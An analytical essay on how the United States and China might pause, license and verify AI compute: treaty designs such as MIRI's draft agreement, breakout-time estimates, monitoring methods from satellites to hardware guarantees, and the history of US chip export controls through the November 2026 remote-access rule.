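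The deal included a snapback, which would restore suspended United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed new sanctions, so the negotiators reversed the default. The old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

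The snapback did not bind the United States, which left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2022 American officials estimated its breakout time in weeks. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire, and UN sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections.

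The legal mechanism worked as designed, but it couldn't reverse what Iran had learned about advanced centrifuges in the meantime. The expiry date also pressured the European governments to use the snapback before they lost it. An agreement on compute could avoid a final deadline by making the power to restore restrictions renewable.

### Ways to pause, switch off or license compute

Several measures could slow a compute buildup without destroying equipment. The times in the table are rough judgements, and the last column lists effects that might outlast the measure.

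| Measure | Reversal in law | Reversal of physical effects | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause installation | One announcement | Weeks or months, less if the chips are waiting on site | Lost growth and more efficient methods |
| Power down chips | One announcement | Hours or days | Lost work and ageing chips |
| Store chips under seal | Agreement of whoever holds them | Weeks | Chips that newer models have overtaken |
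| Let export licences expire | Renewal | Months, as deliveries resume | The buyer's new domestic suppliers |

Powering down is the easiest of these to reverse and so offers the least protection if a government changes its mind. If a country switches off 30% of its chips and then switches them back on, its working compute rises by 43% almost at once. Storing the chips in another country would slow this, but the arrangement would then depend on the host.

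A supplier could license chip sales for six months at a time, so that sales stop unless it renews the licence. It could also suspend a ban for six months, after which the ban would return automatically. In both cases, if the buyer breaks its promise, the supplier can restrict sales by letting the term expire, without making a new hostile decision. But the buyer knows that the supplier could also let a licence lapse over an unrelated quarrel, which gives it a reason to develop its own chips.

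Engineers might one day build the licence into the chip. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mention hardware locks that would stop chips from working without several countries' approval, and "killswitches" with which the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's clusters, but they leave both out of their draft treaty's text. A lock is easier to reverse than a killswitch, because renewing the licence would restart the chips. Secure versions of this hardware do not yet exist, and they consider two to five years of development the most relevant estimate.

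### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and his colleagues work at MIRI, the institute behind the earlier critique of MAIM. They propose halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. Their main limits cap the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a separate limit on groups of chips makes those caps easier to enforce.

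| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approved methods and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100e together | Only at declared and monitored sites |

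Scher and colleagues calculate that a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, enough to train a small model, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. In a version of the paper for a 2026 conference, they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

Countries would have 120 days to move all larger groups of chips into declared sites and would update their registers every 90 days. Scher and colleagues also sketch a tiered version in which sites with more than 100,000 H100e come under control in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. On current estimates, the VNET campus would fall into the first tier and Huawei's Horinger site into the second. Starting with the largest sites helps inspectors, who can find those first, but gives governments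 time to hide smaller clusters.

Fixed limits weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a run of 10²² operations would reach the level that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI. It lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. A conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

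An appendix describes how governments might reach such an agreement in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials and confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems and data centres each year. They also announce large training runs in advance.
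3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to make superintelligence safe and prepare society for it.
6. They build it under continuing controls.

The appendix sets no dates or tests for moving between stages and does not specify what happens if one side stops. The stakes also rise very unevenly. Disclosing data centres carries some risk, but neither country has to give up any chips until the fourth stage, when both accept a ban on frontier training. In Kydd's model, each side would learn little from cooperation in the early stages about whether the other would honour such a ban.

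Withdrawing from the agreement would be legally easy but physically difficult, because a country would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during the 12-month notice period. If it kept them and worked towards superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or attack its projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that had decided to race towards superintelligence would have little reason to give up its hardware before leaving.

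In their conference version, they also accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist.

### A case for gradual stability without compute limits

Measures short of a halt may be enough if superintelligence arrives slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. New drugs would still need trials, and factories would still have to make new products. If so, neither country would face a single moment when it had to strike or be dominated.

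Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and its AI industry better able to survive an attack. He tentatively offers this as an alternative to MAIM and considers resilience and reassurance more suitable than enforced limits.

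Mazarr's plan would require less of governments than the MIRI draft, since a promise not to attack needs no inspections and a government gives up little by making it unless it wants to attack. For the same reason, the promise is a weak signal of a government's intentions. Parts of the plan would also make a later agreement to limit compute harder to reach. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, whereas Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places so that others can monitor them and, if necessary, destroy them. A government that followed Mazarr's advice for several years would have better-protected facilities but would find it harder to prove how much compute it had.

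The two proposals depend on different forecasts. Governments can respond in stages and correct their mistakes if a violation brings only small gains at first, but a gradual response may come too late if automated research turns a small lead into a large one within months. Mazarr's point about slow trials and factories applies better to economic gains than to software, which a developer can improve and copy without building anything.

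### How far a violator could get

The time available for a response depends on breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons a limit needs to gain an advantage that matters. Suppose two countries have agreed to freeze equal stocks of compute. One secretly resumes building and grows at 2.5 times a year, close to the rate at which the computing power of newly sold chips has been rising. After *m* months without detection or response, its stock has grown by a factor of

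2.5^(*m*/12).

After five months the factor is 2.5^(5/12), or about 1.46, so the violator gains 46%. If its rival detects the violation and responds within two months, the factor is about 1.16 and the gain falls to 16%.

The same formula gives the breakout time for any advantage that a government considers dangerous. A violator needs about nine months to build a stock twice as large as the government's, and just over five months to build one 50% larger. The government has to detect the violation, decide what to do and act within that period. If it takes three months to detect the violation and spends another three arguing with its allies, it has missed the five-month deadline.

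The example leaves out several things that could make the violation more dangerous, including better methods. If the violator alone also tripled its efficiency each year, its effective advantage after five months would be about 2.3 instead of 1.46. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a government that had stockpiled chips could expand as fast as it could install them. And a company that had used a fifth of its chips for research could switch the rest to research, giving it five times as much computing power for research without adding any chips.

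Other omissions make the example too alarming. A country might not be able to expand its compute as fast in secret as it does nationally, because large sites are visible and hidden ones are slower to build. The two countries are also unlikely to start with equal stocks. If China began with 2 million H100e and the United States with 12 million, growth by a factor of 1.46 would bring China only to 2.9 million. No one knows how large an advantage in compute would produce a decisive military advantage.

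Scher and colleagues faced the same trade-off between reversibility and breakout time. They chose to let monitored chips keep running, although they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

### One possible sequence

The following sequence is an invented example for the United States and China. It starts with an offer either side could make alone, as in GRIT, and requires more only after the other side has responded. Days count from the first announcement.

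| Stage | Action | Trigger for the next stage | Review | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare | Both list every site above 100,000 H100e and its planned growth | Each list agrees with the other side's estimates to within a factor of 1.4 | Day 60 | Stop updating the list |
| 2. Trial pause | The United States stops adding chips at one of its largest sites and invites China to do the same | China pauses a site with a similar share of its own compute | Day 150 | The pause ends on day 150 unless China has matched it |
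| 3. Joint pause | Both stop adding chips at all declared sites and store new deliveries under seal | Inspectors find every seal and inventory in order at three reviews in a row | Every 60 days | 60 days' notice, then release of a sixth of the stored chips each month |
| 4. Capped growth | Both grow under a shared schedule, and supplier countries issue six-month chip licences that fit within it | None | Every six months | Six months' notice, with licences lapsing at the next review |

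The United States goes first because its lead in compute makes a pause less risky for it. Even if it paused at every site for 90 days while China's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would go from about 2 million H100e to 2.5 million, still far behind. Matching sites by their share of national compute is fairer than matching them by size. Colossus 2 holds roughly a tenth of American compute, and the VNET campus holds about 6% of China's.

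China might still refuse the third stage, since an equal pause would freeze the American lead. The chip licences in the fourth stage are partly meant to answer that objection. They let China grow its compute faster than the United States under the schedule, and Washington can stop renewing them if China exceeds the schedule.

Some violations should delay or reverse the sequence without ending it. If one side finds an undeclared site, the other could have five days to explain it, the deadline Scher and colleagues set for such questions. Without a good explanation, both would stay at the current stage until inspectors had visited. If the site were large enough to matter, both would go back one stage until the violator complied. Both sides would know this penalty in advance.

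The slow exit from the third stage matters most for limiting breakout. If deliveries had continued for six months at a rate that multiplies the installed stock by 2.5 each year, the stored chips would equal 58% of those already installed. A government that released them all at once would gain more than the secret violator gained in five months. Releasing a sixth each month would limit the increase to about 19% after two months. A government could break the seals to move faster, but its rival would know within days. Storing the chips in a third country would slow that government further, and the two sides could avoid most of the problem by reducing deliveries during the pause.

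## What monitoring can and cannot show

A pause on compute protects neither side if one can keep building without the other noticing in time. A government that wants to cheat can misuse data centres its rival knows about, or it can build others in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of catching it into four claims that a monitor has to confirm:

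- The government has described its declared computing work accurately.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- Known data centres are doing no other large-scale work.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

An agreement is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a government that plans to cheat will look for it. If a rival would detect 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden sites, that government will hide a site.

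### Finding sites from outside

Governments can take satellite images of construction and cooling equipment without the rival's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how these signs become harder to recognise as sites get smaller, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Compute (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Comparison with other buildings |
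|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. This figure comes from a single study, in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the ones below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. The figure applies only when nobody is trying to hide the data centres. If a government does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

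Electricity records can help identify a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, or would have to steal them, and a site with its own generators may not appear in them. Aircraft can photograph cooling equipment in more detail than satellites can, but the rival can close its airspace.

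A government might also hide its chips underwater. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine sealed seabed pods, which a Chinese company already operates commercially on a small scale off Hainan. Seawater disperses the heat, so infrared cameras would probably miss a working pod except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to notice, since pods need pressure vessels from large shipyards and only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

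Repairs are the greater obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians would have to raise the pod to reach a failed part. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would be more likely to use underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry.

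### How much a small site could do

A rough calculation suggests why a monitor might concentrate on large sites. An H100-class chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, and performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The duration of a training run is its total number of operations divided by the number of chips and by this rate. The run in the table needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

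| | 100,000 chips | 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 140 MW | About 1 MW |
| Useful operations a second | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time to finish the run | About 145 days | About 53 years |

The larger site would need about as much electricity as some of the biggest known Chinese campuses, so satellites should find it. The smaller one could be mistaken for a supermarket, but it would need half a century to finish the run. A rival might conclude that it can ignore small sites.

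That conclusion would not stay true for long, because training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after four years a model as capable as the one in the example would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 750 chips could complete in about eight months. Newer chips would shorten this further.

A government could also link several hidden sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 MW apiece, which is below the limit of reliable detection. If the slower connections between them reduced their efficiency by 30%, the run would take about 207 days instead of 145. Using more sites would give the rival more chances to find one. If it had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, but a single discovery would expose only a twentieth of the hidden compute.

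Running a finished model requires far fewer chips in one place than training one, because separate copies don't have to exchange data constantly. If each copy needs eight chips, the 1 MW site could run more than 90 copies at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey, covered unauthorised development and left unauthorised use to later research.

The core of the observability objection to MAIM is that even a perfect count of chips would not reveal what they are used for. Changes in a site's power use may help distinguish training from ordinary use, but they don't show what the developer is training.

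### Following the chips and the people

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking AI chips instead of data centres, because sites can be small and scattered. A tracking system would start at the factory, record each chip's buyer and follow later sales. Supplier countries can do this without the rival's consent for the chips they export, but they would need its consent to count chips that the rival makes at home.

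Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could work with today's technology because so few companies make advanced chips and memory. They also think no government could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips. However, they assume that each country applies the controls honestly at home, and they leave open how the United States and China would check each other.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Known smaller companies hold many of the rest, but perhaps a million chips have no known owner, enough for ten clusters like the larger one in the example. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. The sites Epoch AI had located held only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

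Inspectors could check tracking records by visiting a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26%. This method requires the rival's consent, and it cannot find chips that never entered the records, such as smuggled ones.

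A chip might also report its location by using a secret digital key to sign replies to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is unless someone extracts the key and answers from another machine near the server. A chip that stops answering might be broken or stolen. The owner has to keep the chip connected, although a seller could make this a condition of sale. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely. Customer checks under American export rules are meant to narrow that gap.

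The many people who work on a large AI project may reveal what images and records miss. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and neither list covers everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Spies can recruit insiders or intercept messages without the rival's consent, but whistleblower programmes and interviews work much better if the rival agrees, because it can then let its engineers meet foreign monitors regularly.

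Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a violator can limit its project to a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Intelligence is also hard to use publicly. A government that reveals how it learned of a hidden site may lose its source, but other countries may not believe an accusation without evidence.

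### Inside a declared site

If a government consents to inspections, monitors can look inside its data centres. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one as possible models. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that the building matches the plans and has no hidden rooms or pipes. They also install cameras that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them. Similar measures could confirm that nobody has removed chips from a data centre or added new ones.

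What the chips are doing is a harder question, because they can start forbidden work minutes after an inspector leaves, with no change in the hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for hidden sites, like satellite images, as supplements to six main methods. Three of these rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on hardware, and all of them need the rival's consent:

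- Security features in the AI chip keep a signed record of the programs and data it has used. They give the most complete view, but a flaw in the chip may be impossible to repair.
- Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between chips, so monitors can compare it with the declared work. To capture all of this traffic, engineers would have to redesign some of the equipment next to the chips.
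- Sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. They are simpler to add to existing data centres but give only an indirect view of the computation.

Monitors can also repeat part of a training run. The developer hands over its code, data and saved versions of the model from different points in training. The monitors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on chips they trust and compare the results with the saved versions. A dishonest developer may be able to fake these records, so monitors would also need tests to detect forgeries.

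Rerunning declared work doesn't rule out a second, secret task. To check for one, monitors can estimate how much computation the site could have done and subtract everything declared. This method's weakness is its margin of error. In 145 days, the 100,000 chips in the example can perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the monitors' estimate is accurate to within 10%, 5 × 10²⁵ operations could go undetected, enough for 50 training runs at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Baker and colleagues therefore think sensors suit rules under which a small share of undeclared computing would do little harm.

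### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Some engineers want hardware that can enforce rules as well as record violations. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip to check the chip's work against agreed rules. It is called flexible because the rules could be changed later. A secure enclosure would protect the device and disable it if someone tampered with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building these parts into new devices and fitting them to existing chips.

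In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the same two engineers, Aarne and Petrie (2025), argue that such guarantees could let states prove what their AI chips have done and make binding commitments about what the chips will do. They discuss using them to enforce safety rules for training, verify limits on military AI, preserve a balance of power and protect countries' sovereignty. They suggest the guarantees might eventually support a single agreement covering all frontier AI.

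A commitment built into hardware could partly solve the problem of governments changing their minds. A new president would have to defeat or replace millions of devices to escape a limit built into them. The commitment would last only as long as the hardware remained secure and the country had few other chips.

Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could jointly review an existing design, develop a new one together, or each supply a processor for the same device. In the last case, the device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither country could secretly weaken it alone. Duplicating the parts might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the device's price.

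Foreign monitors would also watch production and take apart a sample of finished devices. If they examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but a 1% chance if there are only ten. The sample is therefore more likely to include a compromised device if the goal is to train a large forbidden model, which would take many such devices, than if it is to steal a powerful model, which might take only one.

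Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute. Existing chips without the mechanism would need separate controls, and a country could stockpile those chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that the devices are hard to build and could govern only the most advanced AI.

Hardware restrictions, like export licences that a supplier can let lapse, may alarm the countries that depend on the hardware. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, but it would also let a violator's allies block enforcement.

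### How soon these methods could work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in training methods and efficient training across many sites. Baker and colleagues also think reliable verification is achievable, but are more doubtful about existing chips.

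| Method | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Comparatively quick to set up, but unsuitable as the only safeguard | Usable with little preparation, with uncertain reliability |
| Devices outside the chip | Perhaps ready after several months of focused work | Technical problems remain, and full coverage could take millions of devices |
| Security features in existing chips | Could cover an important part of AI compute quickly | Attackers can probably defeat them |
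| New security features in chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use | Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion |

The main disagreement is about confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that lets an approved program use private data without revealing it to the machine's operator. Harack and colleagues see it as a possible early route to verification, but they want more research into whether it can resist sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. A state with physical control of the chips would have far greater resources, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified for an agreement between the United States and China.

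These forecasts come from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Aarne, who helped develop flexHEGs, and Scher, who led the draft agreement, both coauthored Harack's report. The work by Baker and colleagues was a working paper without formal peer review. Nobody has yet tested a complete system against a government determined to defeat it.

Scher and colleagues are more confident about a simpler approach, in which inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and can switch them off when in doubt. They believe this access would make their draft agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and it removes much of the need for new hardware. But the approach requires far more access than either government has offered, and they expect verification to become harder as AI advances.

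### The cost of transparency

Evidence that a country shares to reassure a rival may also help the rival steal from it or attack it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Records of what chips have computed can contain model weights and training methods, which a rival could copy. Lists of data centres are less useful for theft, but a rival could use them to choose targets.

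Baker and colleagues consider the targeting risk manageable. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and they suggest that deterrence and physical protection would limit the danger. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a data centre cannot retaliate and the strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that an attack can disable one for a long time. But satellites already reveal the largest campuses, so declaring them gives away little. A government would lose more by declaring the small or hidden sites that it expected to survive an attack.

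Engineers can reduce the risk of theft by restricting how much information leaves a site. If a monitoring device were limited to sending 1,000 bytes a day, a trillion-byte model file would take nearly three million years to leak. However, a description of a new training method might fit on a 3,000-byte page and leak in three days. Monitors therefore also need to control what the device sends, for instance by allowing it to report only whether a test was passed.

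Harack and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement:

1. While a data centre works, its chips or network equipment produce short codes that match the data and programs it uses. The codes reveal nothing about the contents, but any later change to the contents would break the match.
2. Both countries build and guard a separate, neutral data centre.
3. The developer sends the original data there in encrypted form, and a program confirms that it matches the codes.
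4. The neutral data centre runs the agreed tests and releases only the results.

In principle, this would let a country prove that it had obeyed the rules without showing its rival any models or code. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. He is more guarded in his earlier report, where he says that no such system will be perfect and that the network-based version still raises many questions about cost and time. The neutral site would also hold both countries' most valuable secrets, making it an exceptional target for spies.

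Monitoring equipment could itself be used for an attack, since a sensor could hide a transmitter or a way to damage the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that has no internet connection and a simple, public design that both sides have examined. Harack and colleagues add that governments should keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so they can admit inspectors without exposing anything else.

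Delay can protect some secrets too. A developer might agree to reveal its training records three months late, when rivals would have less to gain from them. But if a violator needs only five months to build a dangerous lead, the delay leaves two months to examine the records, confirm the violation and respond.

How much transparency governments will accept depends partly on what they think a hidden violation could do. States spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons before they agreed to one. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that believes a hidden AI project could give a rival lasting dominance would want intrusive inspections abroad, but that belief would also make it reluctant to open its own laboratories.

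## United States chip controls on China as a real case

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's compute buildup by restricting Chinese access to AI chips and to the equipment and memory used to make them. It began before it had reliable monitoring. It has tightened the controls many times and eased some of them, so their history is the fullest record so far of one government using reversible steps against another's compute. If the controls are meant to change China's behaviour, China has to know what it could do to get relief.

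### How the controls grew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules. A company that wants to export a controlled item has to apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS usually refused licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it can restrict what TSMC ships from Taiwan.

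The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip controls covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and legally sold the modified chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model underlying R1. In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips to control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. It was poor for training but good for running finished models.

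In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the part that now limits Huawei's output, to its chip controls on China. According to a law firm's summary, Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), that round of rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

Chinese companies could also order chips from foreign factories through an intermediary. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, turned up inside a Huawei processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data centre unless the designer has approved status or other evidence shows that it isn't.

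Each of these steps closed a gap that companies had found in the previous rules. The steps came one after another, but they were not staged as in GRIT, because China's government could not have prevented any of them by holding back.

### The H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a rule, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

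The American government lifted the restriction after about three months, but it could not undo the buyers' response, and sales did not recover. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

The next chip that Washington allowed American companies to sell to China, the H200, was much more powerful. It has the same processing power as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, along with more and faster memory. President Trump announced the change on 8 December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect on 15 January.

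The rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). It did not promise any approvals, and the government would collect a 25% fee. The review covers chips up to about the level of AMD's MI325X, a competitor to the H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also sets conditions that an exporter must meet. American customers must have enough supply, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to the United States. The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

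The ratio could matter a great deal. For China to receive the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' calculation, American customers would have to receive six million, slightly more than the total number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

Orders were too small to test the limit. In February 2026, Nvidia reported that Washington had approved small amounts of chips for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them. Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in.

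### The affiliates rule and rare earths

An export ban on a named company is easy to evade if its subsidiaries can still buy. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule", which extended its restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by firms on certain restricted lists. BIS had previously restricted only the companies it named, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed firm owned 30% of a subsidiary and another owned 25%, the subsidiary would need the same licences as its owners.

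On 9 October China announced new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and Beijing would have reviewed supplies for advanced chipmaking case by case. These rules closely resembled Washington's claim of authority over foreign-made chips.

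Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) recounts that China agreed to suspend its controls of 9 October, and Washington suspended the affiliates rule. A Federal Register notice (2025) stayed the rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, until 9 November 2026.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue the Busan terms until 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, the last day of the original one-year term.

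The affiliates rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again, even if China keeps every promise it made at Busan. The arrangement resembles a snapback, but a date triggers it rather than a violation. If China broke a promise, the rule would not return early automatically, although Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS could reinstate it without further notice. A two-month extension also gives companies little reason to rely on the relief, so they may keep looking for other suppliers.

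The exchange is still the best evidence in this record that the two governments can suspend restrictions together and keep them suspended for a year. It required little trust, because each government could restore its own restrictions within days, and it didn't require either one to limit its compute.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. As exports to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary. BIS had once advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this reasoning.

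The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now closed much of this route. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

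Accounts of when the rule took effect differ mostly because they were written on different days. The announcement is dated 15 November 2026. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lawyers who wrote between those dates could say only that the rule would take effect once published. An interim final rule applies at once, and the agency takes public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027.

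A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than a certain amount of compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. The threshold is therefore equal to

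12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

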